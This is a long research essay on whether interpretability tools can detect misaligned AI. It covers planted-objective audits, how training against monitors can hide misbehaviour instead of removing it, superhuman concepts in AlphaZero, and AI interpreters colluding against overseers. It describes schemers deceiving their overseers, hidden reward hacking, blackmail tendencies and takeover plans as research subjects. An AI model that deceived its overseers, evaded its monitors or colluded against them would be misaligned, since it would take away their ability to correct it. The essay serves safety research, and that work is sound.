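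DeepMind's result only partly supports Segerie, because the linear probe that outperformed the more ambitious tool also reads a model's internals. His objection also looks weaker now that the Jacobian lens has led researchers to a tendency to blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary testing had missed. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still saw big problems with them. Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with these tools, replied that he expected the other methods to be even harder. For verification, at least, the alternatives are no better. Prompting covers only the prompts that someone tried, and no one knows what share of a model's possible bad behaviour they would bring out.

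### An audit that succeeded

The strongest reply to the pessimists is that people have already found a hidden objective in a model without being told what it was. They did this in an experiment that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team had practised in 2019. The model was the one whose replies later showed "reward" and "bias" in the Jacobian lens. Marks and colleagues had taught it about a set of supposed biases but trained it to exploit only some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on.

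Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then investigated it for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and they uncovered the objective using sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies as an ordinary customer would, failed.

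This was a success. The teams had no labelled examples of the objective and did not know which concept to look for, so a probe would have been useless and a dictionary of features ought to have helped. It is harder to say how much the dictionary contributed. The failed team lacked both the weights and the data, so the contest can't show how much each one mattered. In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning and doesn't need access to a model's internals, was a good baseline for the autoencoder. Auditors may therefore not need to examine a model's internals if they can read the documents that taught it its objective.

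The audit doesn't show what share of hidden goals auditors would catch, either. Three teams succeeded, but on only one objective in one model, and they could still miss most others. Anthropic or anyone else could estimate the share that auditors catch by planting hundreds of varied objectives and publishing the results. The estimate would be very useful, but it would cover only the kinds of goal that people had thought to plant.

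A planted goal is also an easier target than one that arises in training. Somebody has to describe a goal to plant it. Here the training data included plain-English documents about the biases, and the goal was made of concepts that already have names, such as reward and bias. A goal that a model acquired because pursuing it happened to earn high scores might not be described anywhere. A team in an auditing game also has good reason to believe there is something to find, and the organisers can confirm when the team has found it. Real auditors who found nothing after a week would not know whether to keep looking, and if they found one bad goal, they would not know whether the model had another.

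Hubinger, in a passage that Segerie quotes, points out a further difference. The planted objective affected the model's answers to all sorts of everyday requests, so auditors had many chances to notice it. A model that would seize power if it could doesn't have to be thinking about doing so, just as a cleaning robot in a factory doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. It might behave well simply because it has learned that this is a good general policy whenever somebody is watching. During an audit, such a model might have no plan in its activations for any tool to read, and auditors would have to work out from its weights what it would do when the opportunity came.

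## What happens when a model is trained on what the tools show

Suppose an audit succeeds, and a tool shows that a model has a habit of deceiving its users. The developer has spent a fortune on this model and won't want to abandon it. The obvious next step is to train it some more, this time counting the alarm as an error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D(h)$$

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *h* is its activations, *D*(*h*) is the strength of the alarm, and β sets how much the alarm counts. Further training will make *D*(*h*) smaller. But a model can stop setting off the alarm either by no longer having the bad thoughts or by having them in a form the detector misses, and the formula rewards both equally. Yudkowsky makes this argument in item 27 of his list on MIRI's website. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes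 against interpretability", because training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Astral Codex Ten explains how this can happen with a network of three neurons that stores "cat" as the activations (0.8, 0, 0.35). Researchers build a probe for that direction, which reads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.76 whenever the network processes cats, and they penalise the reading. The concept helps the network predict text about cats, so losing it would raise the task error. If training instead moves "cat" to, for example, (0, 1, 0) and adjusts the later layers to match, the network predicts as well as before and the probe reads 0. This can happen even if the network has no information about the probe, because training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the sum of the task error and the penalty,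 and that sum is lower when a useful concept is moved than when it is lost.

Deception that earns a model higher scores is useful in the same sense, so training is likely to preserve it. A bad habit that earns nothing is cheap to remove. Yudkowsky's word "partly" leaves open how much of each a developer will get. In experiments, training against a monitor has sometimes improved behaviour, as the survey *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports, and has sometimes left bad behaviour that the monitor could no longer detect, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.)

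### Looking, discarding and training

A developer can respond to an interpretability reading in three ways, and item 27 applies in full only to the third. The first is to look at the reading and leave the model unchanged. Anthropic first included interpretability tools in a pre-release evaluation in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The second is to discard a model that the tools flag and start again, which is the mulligan that Olah hoped for in 2019. The third is to train the model until the tools no longer flag it.

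A developer might have 100 models, of which 70 are aligned, 20 are misaligned in ways the tool shows, and 10 are misaligned in ways it misses. If the developer discards the 20 flagged models, 10 of the remaining 80 (12.5%) are misaligned.

Suppose the developer instead retrains the flagged models. Each round of retraining has a 50% chance of making a flagged model aligned, a 30% chance of leaving it visibly misaligned, and a 20% chance of hiding its misalignment. On average, the first round turns the 20 flagged models into 10 aligned models, 6 visibly misaligned ones and 4 with hidden misalignment. The second round turns the 6 still flagged into 3, 1.8 and 1.2. If retraining continues until no model is flagged, an average of 20 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 14.3 of the original 20 become aligned and 20 × 0.2/0.7 ≈ 5.7 end up with hidden misalignment.

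| What the developer does | Aligned | Visibly misaligned | Misaligned but missed | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| Discards flagged models | 70 | 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Retrains until nothing is flagged | 84 | 0 | 16 | 16% |

Both methods beat releasing every model, so item 27 is no reason to think the tool is useless. Retraining would even beat discarding if it hid the misalignment in fewer than one in eight of the flagged models. But retraining makes the tool's readings uninformative. Before it, the tool caught 20 of the 30 misaligned models, and a clean result lowered the chance of misalignment from 30% to 12.5%. Afterward, every model gets a clean result, including the 16 that are still misaligned. The developer can't tell from the readings whether the true share is 16% or the 30% it would be if retraining had only hidden the problem.

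A developer that would never knowingly release a misaligned model should count only the misaligned models that the tools miss, because it would not release the ones they flag. If it trained one model and gave up when that model was flagged, it would release a misaligned model 10% of the time. The figure would be 12.5% if it discarded flagged models and trained new ones until one passed, and 16% if it retrained a flagged model until it passed.

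*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* argues from this kind of count. A schemer is a model that deceives its overseers to pursue a goal of its own. The paper first assumes that training removes every model the monitor catches and leaves the ratio of aligned models to hidden schemers unchanged among the rest. With the numbers above, the chance of an aligned model then rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the chance of a hidden schemer also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. The paper concludes that anyone concerned mainly with existential catastrophe should almost never train against such a monitor. It then relaxes the assumption, because training might generalise in a helpful direction.

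### Why discarding preserves the test

In my illustration, the advantage of discarding comes from the numbers I chose.

 

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives a more general reason to prefer validation. Suppose 90% of developers' ideas for training an aligned AI would produce a misaligned one, and they have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they try ideas at random and discard every model that fails, aligned models (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%) and misaligned models (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%) pass equally often, so the model they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train models to pass the test, and a slight change to the weights is enough to fool it, misaligned models that would have failed now pass, and the chance that the model they keep is aligned stays at about 10%.

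MacDermott compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

The 50% depends on generous assumptions. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with 18% of the ideas working, or hard, with 2% working. The average is still 10%, but the model that developers end up with has only about a 41% chance of being aligned, because in the hard case they keep training models until a misaligned one passes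 by chance. Discarding models is also expensive, since only 18% pass MacDermott's test and developers would need between five and six training runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, describes a hypothetical in which runs cost $10 billion each and organisations would tolerate throwing away only a few.

That reply also disputes the claim that discarding always gives better odds. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, where *A* means that a model is aligned and *T* that it passes the test:

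$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even. If developers train on the test until every model passes, the first factor falls from 9 to 1 and the test becomes useless. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the odds would be 1.5, which means a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the test and its values are still forming. Nobody knows how often it would happen, and a developer who had trained on the test would have trouble finding out.

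Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggests in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that human brains avoid the problem. On his account, a brain learns its beliefs by predicting what the senses will report, and learns its desires from rewards that depend on those beliefs. The rewards never alter the beliefs, so a person can't earn rewards by scrambling them. In the choice formula given earlier, *U* learns from a reading of *P*, and *P* learns only from the world. To copy this in a language model, developers would have to know which weights hold its beliefs and which hold its desires, and nobody knows how to separate them.

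### A test kept out of training

The usual reply to item 27 is that developers can train on some tools and hold others back for a final check. In the illustration with 100 models, suppose a second tool, not used in the retraining, catches half of the 16 hidden models and flags no aligned ones. Discarding the flagged models leaves about 8 misaligned models out of 92, or 8.5%. As with any pair of tools, the second helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first's. Researchers could measure the overlap by training a model against one detector and checking how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

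Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should study training on model internals experimentally rather than treat it as taboo. He points out that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why the proxy may use a model's outputs but never its internals. Because training generally finds the easiest solution, a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps, because that pushes the model towards having no representations that any probe could read. If developers keep the probe fixed, they can probably train a new one afterwards and use it to check the model.

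Bronson Schoen, another researcher, answered that internals do differ from outputs, because they are the last place a developer can check. A developer who has trained on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning, and one who has trained on the reasoning can still check the activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the activations have become misleading too. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on outputs, since it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

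Pessimists object that developers will use the held-back test more than once. When a model fails, they will change something, try again, and release the version that passes. *Intentional Design*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes present practice as a loop of training, evaluating, tweaking and evaluating again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) holds that developers should train on a model's output and never on its reasoning or on any reading of it. It quotes a joke in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box where training can't touch it, and Toad replies that "there is still selection pressure."

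OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged a mild form of this. They wrote that repairing only the flaws their monitor reveals may nudge the model towards cheating that the monitor can't find, though they had no evidence of it yet. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of the Claude 4 system card in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the training. If Anthropic stops training when enough tests pass, as nostalgebraist suspects, the released model is certain to pass whether or not it is aligned.

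Suppose every snapshot is misaligned, and each has a 10% chance of passing the final test by luck. If developers test twenty snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The real figure would probably be lower because snapshots of one model resemble each other. Inventing new tests for each round helps, but developers will still stop when their best testers run out of ideas.

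This doesn't contradict MacDermott, whose method also picks the first model that passes. The developers in his example get even odds of an aligned model because one idea in ten works. If one in a thousand worked, the same test would give them odds of 9 × 1/999, which is less than a 1% chance of an aligned model, and with enough attempts they would still find one that passed. A held-back test is therefore most useful to people who think good models are fairly common, and the pessimists think they are very rare. A long run of failures would suggest that the ideas are bad, but Yudkowsky warns in item 26 that knowing this doesn't supply a better idea.

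### What developers say they do

Developers have come closest to a shared rule on the chain of thought. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said this showed more wisdom than he had expected from OpenAI, and that it remained to be seen whether the company would walk it back. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a similar norm to the industry, though only "all else equal", and treats monitoring as one layer of defence among several. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an OpenAI paper and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both say that the automated judges in their companies' alignment training don't see the chain of thought.

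In practice, technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, and one of the errors went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Opus 4's reasoning was exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 nevertheless argues that there was little risk of contamination or of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August 2026 report, lists "Quite a Lot" of further exposure of the reasoning to grading pressure.

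Training on activations seems to be rare. Nanda would be very surprised if leading models were trained this way soon, because it would complicate systems that are expensive to break. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days' work. Some critics fear that Goodfire will sell such methods to the leading companies, though Nanda, who has talked to Goodfire, doesn't think that is its main plan.

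For now, activations are still largely available as a held-back test, but Nanda doubts that interpretability tools are good enough to use them that way. In early 2026 he wrote that he trusted no lie detectors, and that the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards were experimental and nothing depended on them. Astral Codex Ten reports that when OpenAI was criticized for design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to weaken its chain of thought, some people proposed interpretability as a substitute, and experts in the field replied that it wasn't ready.

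## Whether methods that work on today's models would work on superhuman ones

Researchers develop interpretability tools on models much weaker than the systems the pessimists fear most. In a 2022 list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why success on these models may not carry over: a superhuman system would think in concepts that people lack, people couldn't judge its plans even if they could read them, and its goals could change as it became more capable, so a correct reading would go out of date. Researchers have the most evidence about concepts, because they have examined a program that plays chess better than any human.

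### Whether a superhuman system would share our concepts

In item 33, Yudkowsky writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applies this even to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and writes that its thoughts very likely wouldn't translate well into anything people could understand, even if they could see past the numbers inside the model.

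For language models, this now looks too strong. Many of the features and directions researchers have found, from buggy code to spiders, match human concepts. But the methods are biased towards concepts that have names. Automated scoring favours features that a language model can describe, and the Jacobian lens and activation verbalizers can only output words. If a model had a concept that no human language expresses, it would probably appear as a feature with a vague label or as part of what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers who could name 70 of 100 features wouldn't know whether the other 30 were noise or concepts that humans lack.

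Language models need human concepts to predict human writing, so they are a poor guide to a system that gets much of its ability in some other way.

The main theoretical reason for expecting shared concepts anyway is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done most to develop. It holds that the world itself favours certain ways of summarising it, so different minds that are good at prediction will arrive at similar concepts. A summary *S* of some detailed facts *X* is good for predicting *Y* if nothing is lost by keeping only the summary:

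$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid S(X))$$

Suppose three dishes on a restaurant bill cost 12, 9 and 15 pounds. A person, a computer program or an alien predicting the customer's bank statement would need only the total, 36. But the cook restocking the kitchen needs to know which dishes people ordered, and the total doesn't tell her that. Minds that need to predict or do different things may therefore settle on different summaries, even in the same world.

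Wentworth guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes down to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly enough, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. Interpretability would then find at best weak correlations that don't generalise, and better methods would not fix its current unreliability. He thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that world. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

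Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is much milder than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that any predictor has to deal with. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern what one can do, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing that people would call effort, so it might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solve them and have no general notion of an easy one. He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective. If he is right, the concepts an overseer most needs to find, such as these two, are the least likely to match the AI's own.

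Another commenter argued that an AI with entirely foreign concepts would pose little threat for a long time. It couldn't understand human books or equations, so it would have to redo science from scratch, and it would be bad at manipulating people. This is a good objection to the extreme version of item 33, but an AI could understand human concepts and still plan in others, as a bilingual person can read one language and think in another.

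Safety researchers were divided early on. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Vika, 2022) collected anonymous comments on Yudkowsky's list from eight members of that team. Of the four who commented on item 33, one agreed for highly intelligent AI, two called it unclear, and one disagreed because the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed likely to be true.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

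Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero offers a better test than language models because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained probes that accurately predicted many human chess concepts from its activations. They also broke the activations into parts without looking for any particular concept, and people could make sense of several of those parts. These results support natural abstraction, but the support is limited because AlphaZero has exactly the same pieces and legal moves as a human player. A general system with different senses and tools would have different things to do, so Yudkowsky expects its concepts to differ from ours.

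In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. To check for signs that such knowledge exists, they first passed 17,184 chess positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games, about 5% more than the 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In the layer that chooses moves, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the grandmasters', so the difference arose inside the network.

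To find individual concepts, the researchers used the fact that AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. For any position, they had a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. They looked for a list of numbers *v*, a direction in the activations, that separates the two:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

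Here *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the network's activations after move *t* of the chosen line and a rejected line. If the activations were (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) would qualify, since 3 is more than 1, but (0, 1) would not, since 1 is less than 2. The first part of the formula favours directions with few nonzero entries. A direction of all zeros also satisfies the condition, so the search has to exclude it. The method doesn't require anyone to specify a concept in advance, and reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids.

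The researchers concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker. They then filtered the candidate concepts twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because directions from human games could account for them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

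Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were then tested on the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
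| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn push makes up for the apparent waste of time because it weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later for a knight and a bishop, and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

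The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their reported counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. A gain of zero would still be unlikely, though less so than with the published standard error. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped to separate this priming from learning, but the study had none.

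The study shows that researchers can locate knowledge in a superhuman system without knowing what to look for, and that experts can probably absorb some of it. This is a better result than item 33 suggests. But the filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. Schut and colleagues expected many of the candidates to be familiar ideas or patterns peculiar to one position, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. The filter could also have removed any concepts that were, and an overseer would care most about those.

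The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts without being able to define them. The researchers write that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and that naming such a concept tends to oversimplify it. This doesn't matter for playing chess, but it matters a great deal for verification, because the study measured success by how often people came to agree with the machine. That measure works when everybody knows the machine is trying to win at chess and has no reason to mislead the people it teaches. If a system's aims were in question, teaching people to agree with it would be a poor way to check them.

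### Judging a plan that you can read

Yudkowsky argues in items 28 to 30 that even if translation works and overseers can read an AI's plan in plain English, they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A powerful AI considers options that people don't think of, and its actions take effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands. A plan that achieves something people can't must also rely on some fact they don't know, if only that these steps lead to this result. In item 36 he compares this to showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study a correct design and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics that nobody had discovered.

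Item 28 was among the items with the most agreement in Vika's survey, but two members of the team rejected item 30. One objected to the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act by an AI. The other wrote that verifying is easier than generating, which is often true. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Similarly, the grandmasters in the chess study missed AlphaZero's ideas but appreciated them once they saw the continuation.

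They could do so because chess has known rules and players can try out a line without consequences. Overseers can't try out a new drug, a financial reform or a piece of molecular machinery this way. Checking the outcome of such plans in advance is about as hard as Yudkowsky says.

Items 28 to 30 are a weaker objection to interpretability than to checking outputs, and can be seen as a reason to want tools that identify an AI's goals. A patient usually can't evaluate a surgeon's plan, and relies on the surgeon being competent and wanting the patient to live. Similarly, if overseers could tell what an AI was trying to do, they wouldn't need to foresee every effect of its plan, only to be confident that the AI would. One of the DeepMind commenters made a similar suggestion about item 29: people might evaluate an AI's reasoning when they can't evaluate the consequences.

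They become an objection again if the tools reveal only the steps of a plan. An overseer could read the whole plan in Soares's story of the laboratory AI and still approve it.

### AI systems as interpreters

The usual answer to both problems is to have AI systems do the interpreting. They already do much of this, including labelling features and describing activations in words. In the chess study, a weaker copy of AlphaZero selected which concepts to show people. An AI interpreter could read millions of features, and one that understood an unfamiliar concept might teach it through examples, as AlphaZero's solutions did.

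Some moderates hope to make the oversight process smarter than the model it oversees, so that the model can't easily exploit the overseers' mistakes. One DeepMind commenter described this as a major hope in 2022. Another thought that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, could achieve this if combined with interpretability.

Using an AI as the interpreter raises the question of why anyone should trust it. If it is much weaker than the system it examines, it may lack the same concepts that people lack. Verbalizers, which are models that describe another model's activations in English, tend to guess, so a weak interpreter would probably describe an alien concept fluently as something else, and the overseers would have no warning. If the interpreter is as capable as the system it examines, it could have a bad goal of its own, and the overseers would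 have to verify that it doesn't, which is the problem they started with.

Yudkowsky thinks that two such systems could also cooperate against their overseers. In item 35, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks a design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve the design, even if they never exchange a message. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences can't reason this way, so the risk of this kind of collusion is a reason not to rely on superhuman interpreters, but doesn't give us a reason to distrust today's.

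Developers could try to avoid the dilemma by going in small steps, with each trusted system helping to check a slightly stronger one. The steps would have to be very reliable. If each had a 95% chance of correctly verifying the next system, ten in a row would succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99% they would succeed about 90% of the time. Researchers can estimate an interpreter's reliability by testing it on models with goals they planted, but a deceptive interpreter that could tell planted goals from real ones could report the planted ones accurately and lie about the rest. Evidence on whether interpreters can make that distinction would be a better guide to how far to trust them than the quality of their explanations.

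### Goals that change as ability grows

A correct reading of a model's goal might also go out of date. In item 15, Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability to break many of the conditions that had kept a system aligned, all at about the same time. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, which is roughly how well a person's genes spread through their own children and those of relatives. It gave people desires that usually led to fitness, such as the desire for sex, but not a desire for fitness itself. Yudkowsky says this link didn't break immediately after farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability. It broke later, when people developed a great deal of technology, including contraception, in a very short time.

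In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, so he expects abilities to survive such a transition better than goals do. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which training corrects. Nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to produce the right behaviour on every case tried so far. Suppose one person wants children and another wants only sex. Without contraception, an option that offers sex and a 10% chance of a child appeals to both of them, so training on such choices would not favour either goal. They choose differently once there is an option that offers sex and no chance of a child.

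The contraception part of the analogy supports interpretability more than it undermines it. Birth rates could fall without any change in the desire for sex. Someone who could read human desires 30,000 years ago would have seen that they didn't include spreading genes, and could have predicted what contraception would do. Someone who had only watched behaviour would have been surprised when birth rates fell.

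Yudkowsky also mentions that people began to reflect on themselves much more and to be shaped by culture, which is the greater difficulty. Someone who takes a vow of celibacy for religious reasons has a goal that no earlier reading of human brains would have found. An AI's goals could change in the same way if it became able to examine and revise them, or if it kept learning after its release.

It is debatable how much we can infer from the single example of evolution. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that training has less of an information bottleneck, since natural selection could only alter a genome, which lays down the beginnings of a brain, while training directly adjusts the weights a model thinks with. He answers that evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence. This answer was stronger in 2022, because developers have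 since trained far more capable models and can study how well their goals hold up, though none of those models has had a real chance to overpower people. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically different goals by default. But he thinks the arguments make this plausible enough to justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

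Members of his company's alignment team disagreed about item 15 in 2022. One agreed with it, expecting AI development and the world to get very crazy very fast once AI reached about human level. Another wrote that fast progress need not be discontinuous. The distinction matters because developers can re-examine a model that changes gradually.

### Reading a model repeatedly during training

AlphaZero is again the nearest example. McGrath and colleagues applied their probes to versions of the network from different stages of training. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, the network first learned how much each piece is worth, then learned much of its basic opening knowledge in a short time and refined it over hundreds of thousands of further steps. Probing a network repeatedly during training can therefore show when it learns something, and these results show that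 it can learn a lot at once.

Whether developers catch a sudden change depends partly on how often they examine the model. If a model became dangerous over 10,000 training steps and they examined it every 1,000, they would get about ten readings during the change. If the change took 500 steps, they would have only a 50% chance of getting a reading during it. They can fix this by saving the model more often, which costs money but needs no new science. They can also stop training while they examine each version, whereas nobody could pause natural selection to examine its results.

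Reading a model more often doesn't help if a change in its concepts breaks the tool used to read it. Researchers could check the chess probes at every stage because they could calculate the right value of each concept for every position. Nobody has a comparable way to check readings of an AI's goals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (Del Rivo, 2024) asks how likely an agent is to suddenly develop new conceptual structures that break a working translator. Del Rivo also thinks alien reasoning would make it easier for a system to hide its thoughts from overseers. A broken translator might well keep returning results that show no problem.

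Some dangerous plans may also not exist until late in training. Item 14 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" argues that a system would first seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers when it expected to succeed. All earlier interpretability readings could correctly show no such plan.

In item 13, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the other alignment problems would first appear after systems start deliberately looking more aligned to deceive their programmers. Models that hide their workarounds already show something like a mild version of this deception. Two of the DeepMind commenters replied that researchers can look for or construct early examples of later problems in weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps if researchers foresee the right problems and their solutions still work on the stronger system. But he expects that training a toy system out of wanting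 to overthrow its makers would produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

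## Reading a goal, changing it, and the time available

Suppose a tool could read goals perfectly and showed that a model planned to kill its makers as soon as the model could. The makers would know not to release it, but they wouldn't know how to build a better one, and they couldn't control what their competitors did next.

In item 26 of his 2022 list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that understanding a system while it is too weak to kill anyone "would just result in us dying with more dignity" if DeepMind refused to run it and Facebook's AI lab destroyed the world two years later. He adds that learning that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't let anyone build a high-strength system that isn't planning to. "Dignity" is less resigned than it sounds, since he said in the 2021 chat *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that people who do better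 work in a losing position are also better placed to use a miracle if one comes.

The argument in item 26 needs both a technical premise, that reading a bad goal doesn't tell you how to replace it, and a political one, that somebody will run a dangerous system anyway. If reading a goal were enough to repair it, rivals could copy the repair. If every developer stopped after a bad reading, researchers could take decades to find a repair, and Yudkowsky thinks a hundred years with unlimited retries would be enough to find one.

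Yudkowsky considers the technical premise the more basic one. When a guest in the chat asked whether his gloom was mainly about technical or social difficulties, he answered technical. He thought a handful of cooperating projects could not align a system powerful enough to stop the next group before their lead ran out. A guest objected that humanity's failure to agree not to build such a thing sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing the problem with remotely plausible levels of coordination.

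### Pointing the search at a better target

In 2022 John Wentworth argued that developers with great interpretability tools could read an AI's goal and change it directly, without an elaborate alignment scheme. He had noticed that people who presented such schemes tended to add that the schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools.

If a system contains a general process that searches for actions leading to whatever goal it is given, researchers could find that process and the part that specifies the goal (the *U* in the formula for choice given earlier), then replace the goal without changing the system's beliefs or its search. In the overdose example, changing the value the silent chatbot puts on harm from +1 to −1 would be enough to make it warn the user.

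Wentworth assumes that training produces a general search process whose goal can be swapped. He also assumes that the system already has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what its user intends, and that researchers can find it. This second assumption is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it holds, developers would not have to define human values, because they could connect the search to a concept the system had already learned.

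One critic thought the idea was a useful baseline but doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search process. The critic also preferred more complicated schemes because they still work somewhat when the tools are poor. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a debater that can show only that certain neurons are active could still warn that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. By contrast, researchers who have found only half of a goal can't replace it.

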